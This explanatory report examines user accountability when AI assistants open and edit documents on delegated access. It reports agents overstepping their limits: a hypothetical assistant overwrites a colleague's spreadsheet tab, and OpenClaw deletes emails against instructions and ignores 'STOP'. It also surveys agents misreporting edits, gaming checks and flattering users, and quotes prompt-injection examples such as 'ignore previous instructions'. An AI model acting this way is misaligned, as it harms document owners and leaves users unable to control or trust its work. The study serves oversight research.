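# User role and accountability when AI assistants work on delegated access to documents

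## What changes when an AI assistant can open and edit your documents?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it. Most people first used these assistants through a chat window, where they typed a question or pasted in some material and read the answer. Lau (2026) writes of the chat window of 2024, in *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork*, that "it was up to you to turn that answer into something useful". (Lau works in marketing at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.) In this kind of use, called prompt-and-reply chat, the person supplies the material and decides what to do with the answer.

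In 2026 the big AI companies began promoting assistants that fetch material themselves. Claude Cowork first appeared in January, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Microsoft has its own Cowork inside Microsoft 365, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July. The user states a goal, and the assistant looks for the relevant files, works through the steps and returns a finished document. A job handed over this way is called a delegated task. It depends on delegated access, meaning that a user or an organisation has given the assistant the ability to read or change documents on someone's behalf.

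Much of the change is convenience, but the assistant now chooses which spreadsheet to open and which figures to copy, which the user used to do. It can also alter files that belong to other people. If the result is wrong, it is much less clear who should be held accountable.

### One budget report, done twice

A hypothetical manager owes her company's board a quarterly budget report on what her department planned to spend, what it spent, and why the two differ. This is a standard task for AI assistants. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) suggests a month-end budget variance as a good first task, and Anthropic offers to reconcile a folder of budget files on its *Claude Cowork* product page.

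First she does it in chat. She opens the finance team's shared folder, finds the current budget, and copies her department's numbers, $2.1 million planned and $2.2 million spent, into the chat window. She asks for a page of commentary, and the assistant writes a few paragraphs explaining the $100,000 overspend. She reads them, rewrites a sentence about contractors that isn't quite right, and copies the text into her report. The commentary might still contain a mistake, but she chose the figures herself, and the assistant couldn't change anything in the shared folder because it had no access to it.

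She could instead delegate the same job to the assistant. She connects it to the finance folder, types "Put together the third-quarter budget report for the board", and goes into a meeting. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* describes how such a task can run: the assistant asks clarifying questions, breaks the job into steps, works across files and tools, checks its own output, and delivers finished files with a summary of what it did.

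The assistant searches the folder and finds two budgets. The June budget gives the department $2.4 million. The August revision cut that to $2.1 million and replaced the June version, though neither file name makes this clear. The assistant opens the June file without asking about it, then builds its comparison in the department's shared workbook. A colleague keeps a tab of contractor forecasts there, which he has spent two weeks correcting by hand. His numbers don't match the June budget, so the assistant overwrites them with numbers that do. It then drafts the report and checks it against the workbook. The two agree because both are now based on the same out-of-date file.

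The manager comes out of her meeting to a tidy report showing her department $200,000 under budget, though it is actually $100,000 over. She skims the report, thinks it reads well, and sends it to the board.

This can happen even when every safeguard works as designed. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026) warns that searches may return incomplete results when an organisation's source data is outdated, and tells users to treat generated documents as drafts. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says that Claude Cowork needs explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file. Overwriting a tab doesn't delete a file, so it wouldn't trigger that requirement. Another prompt might have stopped the edit, depending on the approval mode the manager had chosen.

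She could have opened the June file by mistake in chat, too, since people often pick the wrong version of a spreadsheet. But she would have had the file and its date in front of her and might have remembered the August cut, and her colleague's tab would still be there.

The reported time savings help explain why she delegates anyway. Lau says his weekly reporting took about 30 minutes before Cowork and takes about five with it. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Work cut its finance team's month-end close and forecasting from days to hours. Both accounts come from companies describing their own products, and neither includes an error rate.

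### Context, connectors and tools

Context is the information the model works from when it acts: the user's instructions, the files it has opened, anything a memory feature has carried over from earlier sessions, and the results of its own previous steps. In the chat version, the manager put nearly all of this together by hand, while in the delegated version she supplied one sentence and a folder, and the assistant gathered the rest by searching. The August revision was in the folder but never entered the context, so it had no effect on the report.

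Lau thinks a great result depends far more on whether the assistant has enough context than on the wording of the prompt, which is "almost never" what separates it from a mediocre one. He recommends having the assistant repeat the request back and ask questions before it starts, such as which time period the user means. That would have given the manager a chance to mention the August revision, though it wouldn't have guaranteed it, since the assistant has to notice that there is something to ask about.

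A connector lets an assistant reach an outside service, such as a document store or a mailbox. OpenAI calls these connected apps, and its *Plugins in ChatGPT* says they "link external accounts, information, and actions". The assistant uses a read tool to search or look at content and a write tool to change something.

Claude's connector for Microsoft 365, for example, could at first only search and read. According to Anthropic, it gained write tools on 7 July 2026. These can draft and send email, manage calendar events, and create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's document stores. Microsoft Teams stayed read-only. Before employees can use the write tools, an administrator of the company's Microsoft accounts has to consent to the wider permissions, and an administrator has to enable the tools for the organisation.

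With only read tools, the manager's assistant could still have picked the June budget, and the board could still have received the wrong number, but the colleague would have kept his forecasts. Removing write access would therefore have prevented only the second mistake, and the first needs a different remedy.

The tools' access usually depends on the user's account. Microsoft says its Cowork tool can use only the data that the user's Microsoft 365 account may open. That keeps the assistant out of files the manager cannot see, but it does not protect the colleague's tab, because the manager can edit that workbook too, even if she would never touch his part. Claude Cowork runs its code in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, which protects the user's computer. Anthropic notes that this isolation does not change what the assistant can do through access the user has already granted.

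### The people involved

The manager is the user. She set the goal, connected the folder and sent the report.

Her employer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the assistant to use. It bought the product, and its administrators decided which connectors and write tools staff could have. Someone sorting out their own tax records at home is both user and deployer.

The provider is the company that supplies the assistant, designs its search, prompts and default settings, and writes the terms of service. An assistant can have more than one provider. Microsoft sells its Cowork under its own name but runs it on Anthropic's models, so a customer's complaint about a bad edit involves both companies' work.

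The documents also have owners, none of whom asked the assistant for anything. The colleague owns the contractor tab in the everyday sense that he maintains it and others expect him to, whatever the company's legal rights over the file. The finance team owns both budgets and left the old one in the folder.

The last group is the people who rely on the result, here the board, who may not know that an assistant was involved. Delegated work tends to have readers like this. Lau's rule of thumb is that chat suits a thought in your own head, and Cowork suits something you will hand to someone else.

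Providers give the user the job of approving the assistant's work before it reaches anyone else. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* says, "Nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it." In the example, that was true of the report, which went out only because the manager sent it, but the colleague's tab had changed before the manager looked at anything.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

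People in the company could give several different answers about who is responsible for the wrong number and all be right, because "responsible" has at least four meanings.

Being responsible for an outcome can mean having caused it. The assistant's choice of the June file, the finance team's failure to archive that file, and the manager's decision to press send all caused the error. Most accidents have several causes like this, and a cause need not be a person, as when a frozen pipe is responsible for a flood.

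Being responsible for something can mean that it is your job. It was the manager's job to report to the board before anything went wrong, and it was still her job after she delegated the work to an assistant, just as it would have been if she had delegated it to a junior analyst. It was the colleague's job to keep the contractor forecasts correct, and he was doing it.

Accountability can mean deserving blame, which depends on what a person knew, what they could have found out and how much control they had. Two managers with the same job might send the board the same wrong number from a report. If one skimmed the report for two minutes and the other checked the totals against the workbook and found that they matched, the first seems more to blame.

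Responsibility can also mean owing compensation, which depends on law and contract and may have little to do with blame. In many legal systems, an employer pays for harm its staff cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Liability is the legal obligation to pay compensation or take a penalty. Accountability is the wider duty to explain an outcome and accept consequences for it, whether in court or within an organization.

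Arguments about AI mistakes make no progress when people switch between these meanings. "She's responsible, she sent it" is plainly true of the manager's job, but it doesn't follow that she deserves all the blame, let alone that she should pay. The assistant is clearly among the causes, but it has no money to pay with and no job to lose. If it carries less responsibility than a human assistant would, the rest has to fall on somebody else, or on nobody.

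### How common delegated work is

Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) provides public figures on what people delegate. It sampled 1.2 million Cowork sessions from more than 600,000 organisations between 11 and 31 May 2026, and an automated system sorted the sessions into 20 kinds of work. The largest category, at 33.4%, was business process and operations, which includes pulling scattered updates into one report and reconciling spreadsheets. Content creation and copywriting, which includes drafts, slide decks and proposals, came second at 16.4%. Software development made up only 8.7%. None of the 20 categories is specific to finance, so the manager's budget report would most likely count as business process and operations.

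These shares come from a rate-capped sample, meaning that Anthropic collected sessions up to a fixed maximum per hour instead of taking a fixed percentage of traffic. If the cap were 1,000, an hour with 2,000 sessions and an hour with 50,000 would each contribute 1,000. The sample therefore under-represents the busiest hours of the day and cannot show how many Cowork sessions there were or whether use was growing. Roughly 5% of the sessions were personal, and no human checked the labels. The categories cover only the kind of work, not how many sessions changed an existing file, how many of those files belonged to someone else, or how often the result was wrong.

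OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than a million people were using Codex, its coding agent, for work outside software development. Anthropic's Economic Index, an ongoing study of how people use Claude, describes a quick shift from a year earlier, when most use was conversation, to sessions that increasingly consist of long tasks the assistant carries out by itself. Documents and reports were the main output of 15% of chat and Cowork sessions combined, and of 20% of the work-related ones. The index does not report these percentages separately for chat and Cowork, so it cannot show how many of the documents came from delegated tasks.

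The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. People who write blog posts in a programming tool are surely an unusual group, which may explain some of the gap, but the requests were similar and the output was the same kind of document.

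AI products are also starting to remove the separation between chatting and delegating from their interfaces. Claude's chat and Cowork began sharing a home page in July 2026 and a memory in August, and on 16 September Anthropic began rolling out a version in which the user no longer chooses between them. Every conversation now starts as a chat. Anthropic says Claude uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs them, with permission to read, edit and create the files the user has chosen. *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to merge its Chat and Work tabs, starting with a limited group. OpenAI has begun testing a single usage allowance for both, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*. At the end of November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* help page still listed them as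 separate choices.

When the two modes were separate, a user could at least tell from picking "Cowork" or "Work" that she was about to hand something over. In the merged product, a manager can ask what the third-quarter budget was and have an edited workbook three messages later, without ever having picked a mode.

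## Who decides what the assistant reads and remembers?

When the manager delegated her budget report, the assistant's context included the June budget but not the August revision. This resulted from a series of smaller selections by the assistant, not from a decision by anyone at her company. The assistant selected from instructions, memories and search results that the manager mostly never looked at.

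Anthropic tells people choosing between its products that in chat "you assemble the output", while in Cowork "it assembles the output". Cowork also gathers most of the material it uses to produce that output.

### How the assistant builds its context

Providers measure a model's context window, the amount it can take in at once, in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens are about 500 pages of text, and most of the newest Claude models have a context window of a million tokens in Cowork.

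Some of that space goes to standing instructions. The provider writes some of these, and the user can add her own. In Claude Cowork, hers are called global instructions and apply to every session. They might describe her job or the tone she likes, and she can read and change them in the settings. Microsoft's Cowork has custom skills, instruction files that the user keeps in OneDrive. She can have up to 50, and Microsoft's *Application card* explains that Cowork finds them automatically at the start of each conversation.

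Folder instructions apply to one folder on the user's computer, and Claude reads them when she selects that folder. She can write them herself, but Anthropic notes that Claude can also update them on its own during a session. If Claude recorded in July that departmental totals come from the June budget, that instruction would still be there in October, and she might not know it existed.

A user can also group related tasks into a project, which has its own instructions, files and memory. Anthropic says that Cowork does not change a project's contents. Anthropic's *Organize your tasks with projects in Claude Cowork* explains that a project also draws on memory from the user's other chats unless she turns that off.

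Memory carries information over from earlier conversations. Cowork now shares a memory with Claude's chat, but uses it only when running in the cloud. Claude saves short topics as the user chats, without being asked. These include her role, the people in her work and her ongoing projects, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude leaves out sensitive subjects like health and religion unless she opts in. She can read, correct or delete every saved topic in the settings.

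Memory is on by default for individual plans, but in a company an account owner has to enable it first. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* points out that no general setting keeps memory on for chat and off for Cowork. The user has to switch it off for each task before she sends the first message, and she can't change the setting midway. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories Claude made from it. If the manager discussed her $2.4 million budget in June and later deleted the conversation, the assistant could still use the old figure in her October report without opening any file.

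As of June 2026, Microsoft's Cowork carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. Microsoft's Copilot chat does have a memory, which Patton (2026), who works at Microsoft, divides into two kinds in *A closer look at Work IQ*. The user creates explicit memory by asking Copilot to remember something, and Copilot builds implicit memory by inferring things from the user's chat history. ChatGPT's memory can include information from a connected Google account, and OpenAI notes that disconnecting the account does not delete saved memories.

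Most of the context for a delegated task comes from search. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a "just in time" approach, in which the assistant starts with little more than file paths and links and opens files as it needs them. It uses folder structure, file names and timestamps to guess which files matter, and what it finds in one file affects where it looks next.

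Microsoft 365 Copilot does more of the selection in advance. Its Work IQ system draws on the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, and keeps a semantic index that matches material by meaning as well as keyword. A search for "department budget" could find a file called "FY26 spending plan". Patton says the index produces a limited set of candidates for the next stage, so if the August revision isn't among them, it never reaches the model. Work IQ is on by default for people with the right licence. They can turn it off with a button, but Copilot still uses attachments, the web and their personalisation settings.

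The user can see part of this process. Claude Cowork shows its progress at each step, and Copilot cites its sources. The manager could have found the June file in a record like that. But the August revision wouldn't have appeared there, and she would have noticed it was missing only if she remembered that it existed.

Each step the assistant takes then adds its result to the context, including any mistakes. For example, the assistant checked the manager's report against a workbook it had just altered. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, says that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors were independent, the system would complete all 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

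For a large job, the assistant may split the work among sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own contexts. Anthropic's engineers say each might go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If a sub-agent read a footnote saying "superseded in August" and left it out of its summary, the warning would not reach the main assistant.

When the context window is nearly full, the assistant summarises the older material and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The model decides what goes into the summary, and the user may see only a message that Claude is "organizing its thoughts". Anthropic preserves the full chat history so that Claude can refer back to it, but the context window no longer contains all of it.

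### What the manager gave up and what she took on

The manager no longer picks the passages the assistant reads, so she can't be sure what it has missed. The assistant also decides what to save for next time and what to drop when space runs out.

She still decides which folders to connect. Claude Cowork can normally read and change local files only in those folders, but with computer use, Claude clicks and types in the applications on her screen and can reach files elsewhere through them. She can turn off memory or Work IQ. She also writes the brief and can make it as narrow as she likes. Microsoft suggests telling Copilot "Use this file only."

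The manager's new job is to keep the files clear enough for a stranger to understand. A finance team can work with two similarly named budgets because everyone on it remembers the August cut. The assistant has only the files' names, dates and contents, so somebody has to archive the old version, label the current one and check who can open each file. In the example, the files belong to the finance team, so the manager may not have the authority to do this.

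She also has to maintain the assistant's memory. A correction to a saved topic applies to every later conversation, and so does any mistake she misses.

### Old versions and irrelevant files

Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers if the user points it at an earlier version of a file. It recommends naming the right file when several similar ones exist, and asking Copilot to confirm the publication date and show the exact section. This advice mainly helps users who already suspect that there is more than one version.

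Timestamps don't solve the problem. If someone opened the June budget in September, fixed a typo and saved it, the June file would have a later modification date than the August revision.

Connecting more folders could help the assistant find the right version, but irrelevant files can also make its work worse. Models get worse at recalling what is in their context as it grows, a problem engineers call context rot. Anthropic's engineers trace this partly to the way language models relate every token to every other token, so that ten times as many tokens means a hundred times as many pairs. They say the effect appears in all models, though it is milder in some. Researchers have also measured the damage that distracting files do when assistants edit documents.

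They advise aiming for the "smallest possible set" of tokens that will produce the right result. If the manager connects the whole finance drive just in case, she may get a worse report than if she had connected one folder.

### Folders that too many people can open

OpenAI says ChatGPT can open only the Google Drive files that its user can open, the same limit Microsoft applies to its assistant. This limit protects a file only if somebody set the file's permissions correctly.

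Suppose that three years ago someone in HR shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake. Now a manager asks the assistant to explain her staff costs. It searches by meaning, finds the spreadsheet, and includes her colleagues' salaries in a paper for the board. The manager never went looking for the salaries, and the assistant stayed within her permissions. The spreadsheet was exposed before the company had an assistant, but this did little harm while nobody knew it was there.

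Information can also move between applications. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives the example of Claude analysing data in Excel and moving a chart into a PowerPoint presentation without the user directing it to. Disconnecting a source may not remove everything the assistant took from it, because memories can outlast the connection.

Administrators can prevent some of this. In ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces with the relevant controls, they can block entire shared drives. Anthropic advises individuals to create a dedicated working folder instead of granting broad access, and to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive local files, "like financial documents". The advice about sensitive files conflicts with Anthropic's offer to reconcile a folder of budget files. A manager who followed it strictly could not delegate a budget report from files on her own computer.

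### Instructions hidden in documents

A document can contain text written to take control of the assistant, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. It works because the user's request and the contents of a file both reach the model as text, and the model can treat the file's contents as the user's request. Anthropic's example is an email with orders to ignore previous instructions and transfer $1,000. In the finance folder, the attack might be a line of white text in a contractor's quote, with instructions for any AI that reads it to email the department's budget to an outside address.

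Anthropic says an attack can succeed only if the assistant can both read material from outside the sources the user trusts and take actions that could harm her. Removing either ability makes an attack more difficult. Even an internal budget report can meet both conditions, because quotes and invoices come from outside the company and Claude's Microsoft 365 connector can now send email. Without write tools, the assistant couldn't send the budget anywhere, but text hidden in a quote or invoice might still affect what the report said about the contractor.

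Anthropic trains Claude to recognise hostile instructions and scans untrusted content as it enters the context. In automatic mode, a further check reviews most actions before they run. Anthropic still describes the chance of an attack as "non-zero" but doesn't give a rate.

It also tells users that they shouldn't expect to validate every command and should instead watch for odd patterns, such as Claude opening files they didn't mention. This advice is hard to apply to a delegated task. The manager's one-sentence request named no files, so every file the assistant opened was one she hadn't mentioned.

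### Instructions lost in compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on a Mac mini, to go through her email. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

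Her screenshots show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands to clear out old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut it down. Reports differ on how much she lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempted deletion.

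Yue blamed compaction. The workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in the process the agent "lost my original instruction". Her explanation is consistent with the software's documentation. *Context Window & Compaction*, published when the software was called Clawdbot, describes a feature, on by default, that replaces older conversation with a summary and keeps only recent messages intact.

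Her explanation is probably right, but not certain. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction she could find in the agent's files that told it to be proactive. When someone on X asked about those instructions, she replied that she might have missed something and that this was "the part I haven't figured out yet". Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, because those messages were new.

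Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built an experiment around her case. They gave an agent an inbox and tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it into a summary, then sent a message such as "continue" that didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

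Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction made deletion more likely, but keeping it didn't always prevent deletion. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model that anyone can download, and the current leading models may well do better.

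*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions in which people used Claude Code to write software. The researchers extracted 269 constraints that users had set and checked whether each one appeared in the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall. They dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This evidence comes from programming, but office workers give the same kinds of instruction.

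The researchers think this happens because an agent can reread its own files to recover what it is building, while an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation. They counted missing instructions but did not measure how often the agents then broke them.

Suppose the manager had told her assistant, "Leave the contractor tab alone." Those summaries dropped this kind of instruction most often, and she couldn't tell from a finished report that it was missing. In separate tests, Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on long tasks whether compaction came early or late, so good work is not evidence that the assistant still has all its rules.

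A quarterly report probably won't fill the newest models' limit of a million tokens, roughly 2,500 pages, so she might never encounter compaction with them, but a large inbox or a year of project files could trigger it. Stating a rule emphatically helps a little. In one of Wang and colleagues' setups, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share of rules that the summary kept from 9% to 22%. They got much better results from a small second model that read only the user's messages, kept a separate list of her constraints and attached it to each summary. The list captured more than 90% of them.

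A provider would have to build that. The user can do something similar by putting lasting rules in her global or project instructions, which the software can reload after a summary. According to Windows Central, Yue's agent described much the same remedy in its apology, telling her that it had now written her rule into memory.

### People leave things out too

People aren't especially good at choosing the context by hand, though these failures make it look attractive. Even with the right budget open, the manager might have pasted in the totals without the email that explained the August cut. Finding and copying material is tedious, so people may stop before the model has everything it needs.

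Providers promote their assistants as saving users the work of supplying context. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that a user can explain once how her team defines its metrics, and Cowork will use those definitions in every later quarterly review "with no rebriefing". Microsoft says Work IQ saves people from writing long prompts and uploading reference material. One of Patton's sample prompts asks Copilot to find what a colleague said about a topic in a past meeting, which the user can't paste in herself if she remembers only that someone said it.

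These arguments are reasonable, but they include no figures on how often people omit something important or whether the assistant omits less. The assistant's omissions are also harder to spot. A manager who forgets to paste in a document can at least look back at what she supplied, but if the assistant misses one in a folder of 300 files, she may never learn that it was there.

Anthropic's engineers expect agents to work with "progressively less human curation" as models improve. But in the same post, they suggest that finance and legal work might suit a hybrid approach, in which some material goes into the context at the start and the assistant searches for the rest. The manager would then name the August revision in her request. This would take one more sentence, but she would have to remember that the finance team had revised the budget.

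## What work is left for the user?

If the manager had named the August revision in her request, her report would probably have been right. Thinking to specify the right version is now part of her job. She no longer copies figures or drafts commentary, but she has to brief the assistant, set limits on what it may touch, watch it work, answer its questions, review the result and repair any damage. In the example, she briefed the assistant in one sentence, skimmed the report and did none of the other tasks.

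In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), AI models rated how far agents could take over the tasks of many occupations. The most common rating was that an agent could do substantial parts of a task, and the models rated very few tasks as ones agents could finish without a human step. Clerical work rated high because it is done on a computer, starts from a stated goal and ends with someone else accepting the result. Preparing a budget report fits this description. These ratings are the models' opinions, not tests of what agents can do.

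### Briefing and supervising

The best figures on who decides what come from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

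Some decisions don't fit neatly into either group. The choice of budget is part of the plan, and the manager would have had a firm view on it. But the choice came up only when the assistant was deciding which file to open, so the assistant made it.

A typical session has about four prompts, and each sets off around ten actions by Claude. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Claude rated every user's expertise at the task, which need not match their job title. For example, Anthropic counts an accountant with no experience of Python as an expert if they can spell out the rules that a reconciliation script has to follow.

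Novice sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Success counted as verified if the classifier judged that the user had succeeded and found hard evidence, such as a passing test. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%.

The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, so a smooth session could make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, but that doesn't remove this problem. It also couldn't see whether anyone used the work afterwards. The result is still believable, since the most useful thing the manager could have brought to her budget report was her memory of the August cut.

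As users gain experience, they stop checking each step but continue to monitor the work. CFA UK, the British society for investment professionals, summarises another Anthropic study, in which new Claude Code users let every action through automatically in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

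Users need to be available to answer the assistant's questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it, and a manager in a meeting can't answer.

In chat, back-and-forth between the user and the assistant often improves the work. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 Claude conversations, found that friction leading to clarification, refinement or learning occurred mostly in high-stakes, non-routine tasks such as drafting legal documents. A delegated task probably leaves less room for such exchanges, because the assistant may have finished before the user sees anything she would want to correct.

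Some people supervise several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Inside OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of that output is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but the employees' reading speed surely hasn't increased at the same rate.

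### What experienced users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a post by a Reddit user who babysits most of an agent's actions, so that "the process ends up taking several times longer than just doing it myself". The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 6,623 cases in which an agent had carried out a delegated task in a way its user didn't expect or want. They sorted these cases into 23 categories and seven groups, and named the scheme MANDATE after the groups' initials.

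| Group | Share of reported failures | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on without progress, wastes money or stops too early |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an edit that it never made |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | It changes things outside the task, or doesn't ask first |
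| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounds too certain or flatters the user |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals private data to the wrong people |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It passes a check without doing the job |

These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. Only 4,367 of the posts, or 2.7%, described a failure. The researchers used a language model to find these posts. In a test against human labels, the model was nearly always right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the posts that described one.

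They also left out cases in which the agent wasn't capable enough. The colleague's overwritten tab would clearly count as a breach of autonomy boundaries. The outdated budget might not count as anything, unless the assistant told the manager it was using the current one.

Over the 18 months, adherence failures, which include ignored instructions, fell from 31% of reports to 21%, while the share of runaway, wasteful or unfinished runs rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and users responded by giving them longer tasks, which have more opportunities to go wrong. That may be right, but when one category's share falls, the combined share of the others rises even if those problems haven't become more common.

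The posts come mostly from programmers. The researchers looked for communities about writing, research and administrative work, but those they found had fewer than 100 members and little activity. Complaints about runaway agents were most common in two communities whose members run small models on their own computers, so the 29% may be too high for someone using Copilot on a spreadsheet. Programmers can also often see that a file hasn't changed or a test has failed, but false claims of finished work may be easier to miss in a long report.

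In July and August 2026, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. Almost half worked in software engineering, but 71% used agents for writing and editing, and 55% for administrative tasks. Each person read short scenarios about five of the 23 categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

Raters tended to consider more serious failures harder to notice (across the 23 categories, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing information, at 4.14. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated security bypasses had experienced one, and only 1 of the 14 who rated information exposure had experienced that. By contrast, 13 of the 16 who rated flattery had seen it.

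These are opinions about scenarios, and people may assume that a hidden failure is a bad one, which would produce the correlation by itself. The counts of who has experienced each failure also miss some cases, because someone whose agent quietly bypassed a security control would not know to report it.

People easily forget even the failures they notice. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure they had experienced, and none mentioned flattery. A company that asks its staff how an AI assistant is doing will probably hear about a small part of what went wrong.

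The survey also shows that people treat a lot of repair work as normal. One participant compared the agent's changes with the original, discarded them all and did the fix by hand. Another didn't use an over-engineered change and restarted the discussion. One rated the failure slightly serious and the other not at all serious, and both said they would delegate again. Changing the instructions was the most common longer-term fix, at 36% of the strategies people described. Others cut the agent's permissions or began checking its work themselves.

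### Regretting an email that was fine

Some people are unhappy with delegated work even when it is good. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this delegation regret. The user regrets an action that went beyond what they would have authorised, rather than an error.

Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, for five tasks. It had to find a tuition deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and work out which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, the students rated it on several scales from 1 to 5.

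Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10, and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. The wish for the agent to ask before acting was 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the others. All 20 students objected to OpenClaw sending the email without asking. One thought this was risky "but it did a good job with the information provided". Another acknowledged telling it to send the email once it was written, but still expected a chance to review it first in case something needed adding or removing.

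The researchers designed the assignment check to have the highest stakes, yet it scored about the same as planning a schedule. The agent only named a file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes aren't enough to make people want control. People seem to want it when others will see the action and nobody can undo it. In the schedule task, 8 of the 20 participants had a milder version of the same reaction when they were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

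The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five results, at 3.70, with the others between 4.30 and 4.80. Some of the lost trust may therefore be due to the email's quality, although the regret they described was mostly about the sending. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the version of OpenClaw they used, unlike many assistants, sends emails without showing a draft. The documents were invented and the email went to a test account. The researchers think real stakes would make the reaction stronger, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

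It is also unclear how long such caution lasts. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people from a Milan technical university saw an AI's answers to questions about videos and chose how they would use it for a similar task. In 59% of 392 trials, they said they would use it but check its output, and in only 12% did they fully delegate. Even when they gave it the highest trust rating, they planned to check its output in 37 of 64 trials. But these were intentions, and over just seven tasks, people moved towards full delegation more than their trust ratings could explain. The Claude Code users who came to approve everything automatically may well have started with similar intentions.

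### Whose work does it feel like?

In the 2025 paper *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace asked 23 visitors to a Sydney museum to write a short science-fiction story with GPT-3.5. Twelve had only a chat window. The other 11 also had a document that both they and the AI could edit.

People with only the chat window more often said that the AI did most of the work. One compared it to "giving the recipe of a cake to someone" and added that "it does not feel like my work". People with the shared document more often said that the story contained their own words and that the AI had helped them improve it. This is weak evidence at best, because the groups were small and none of the differences in the ratings was statistically significant. It also dates from 2023 and concerns only fiction.

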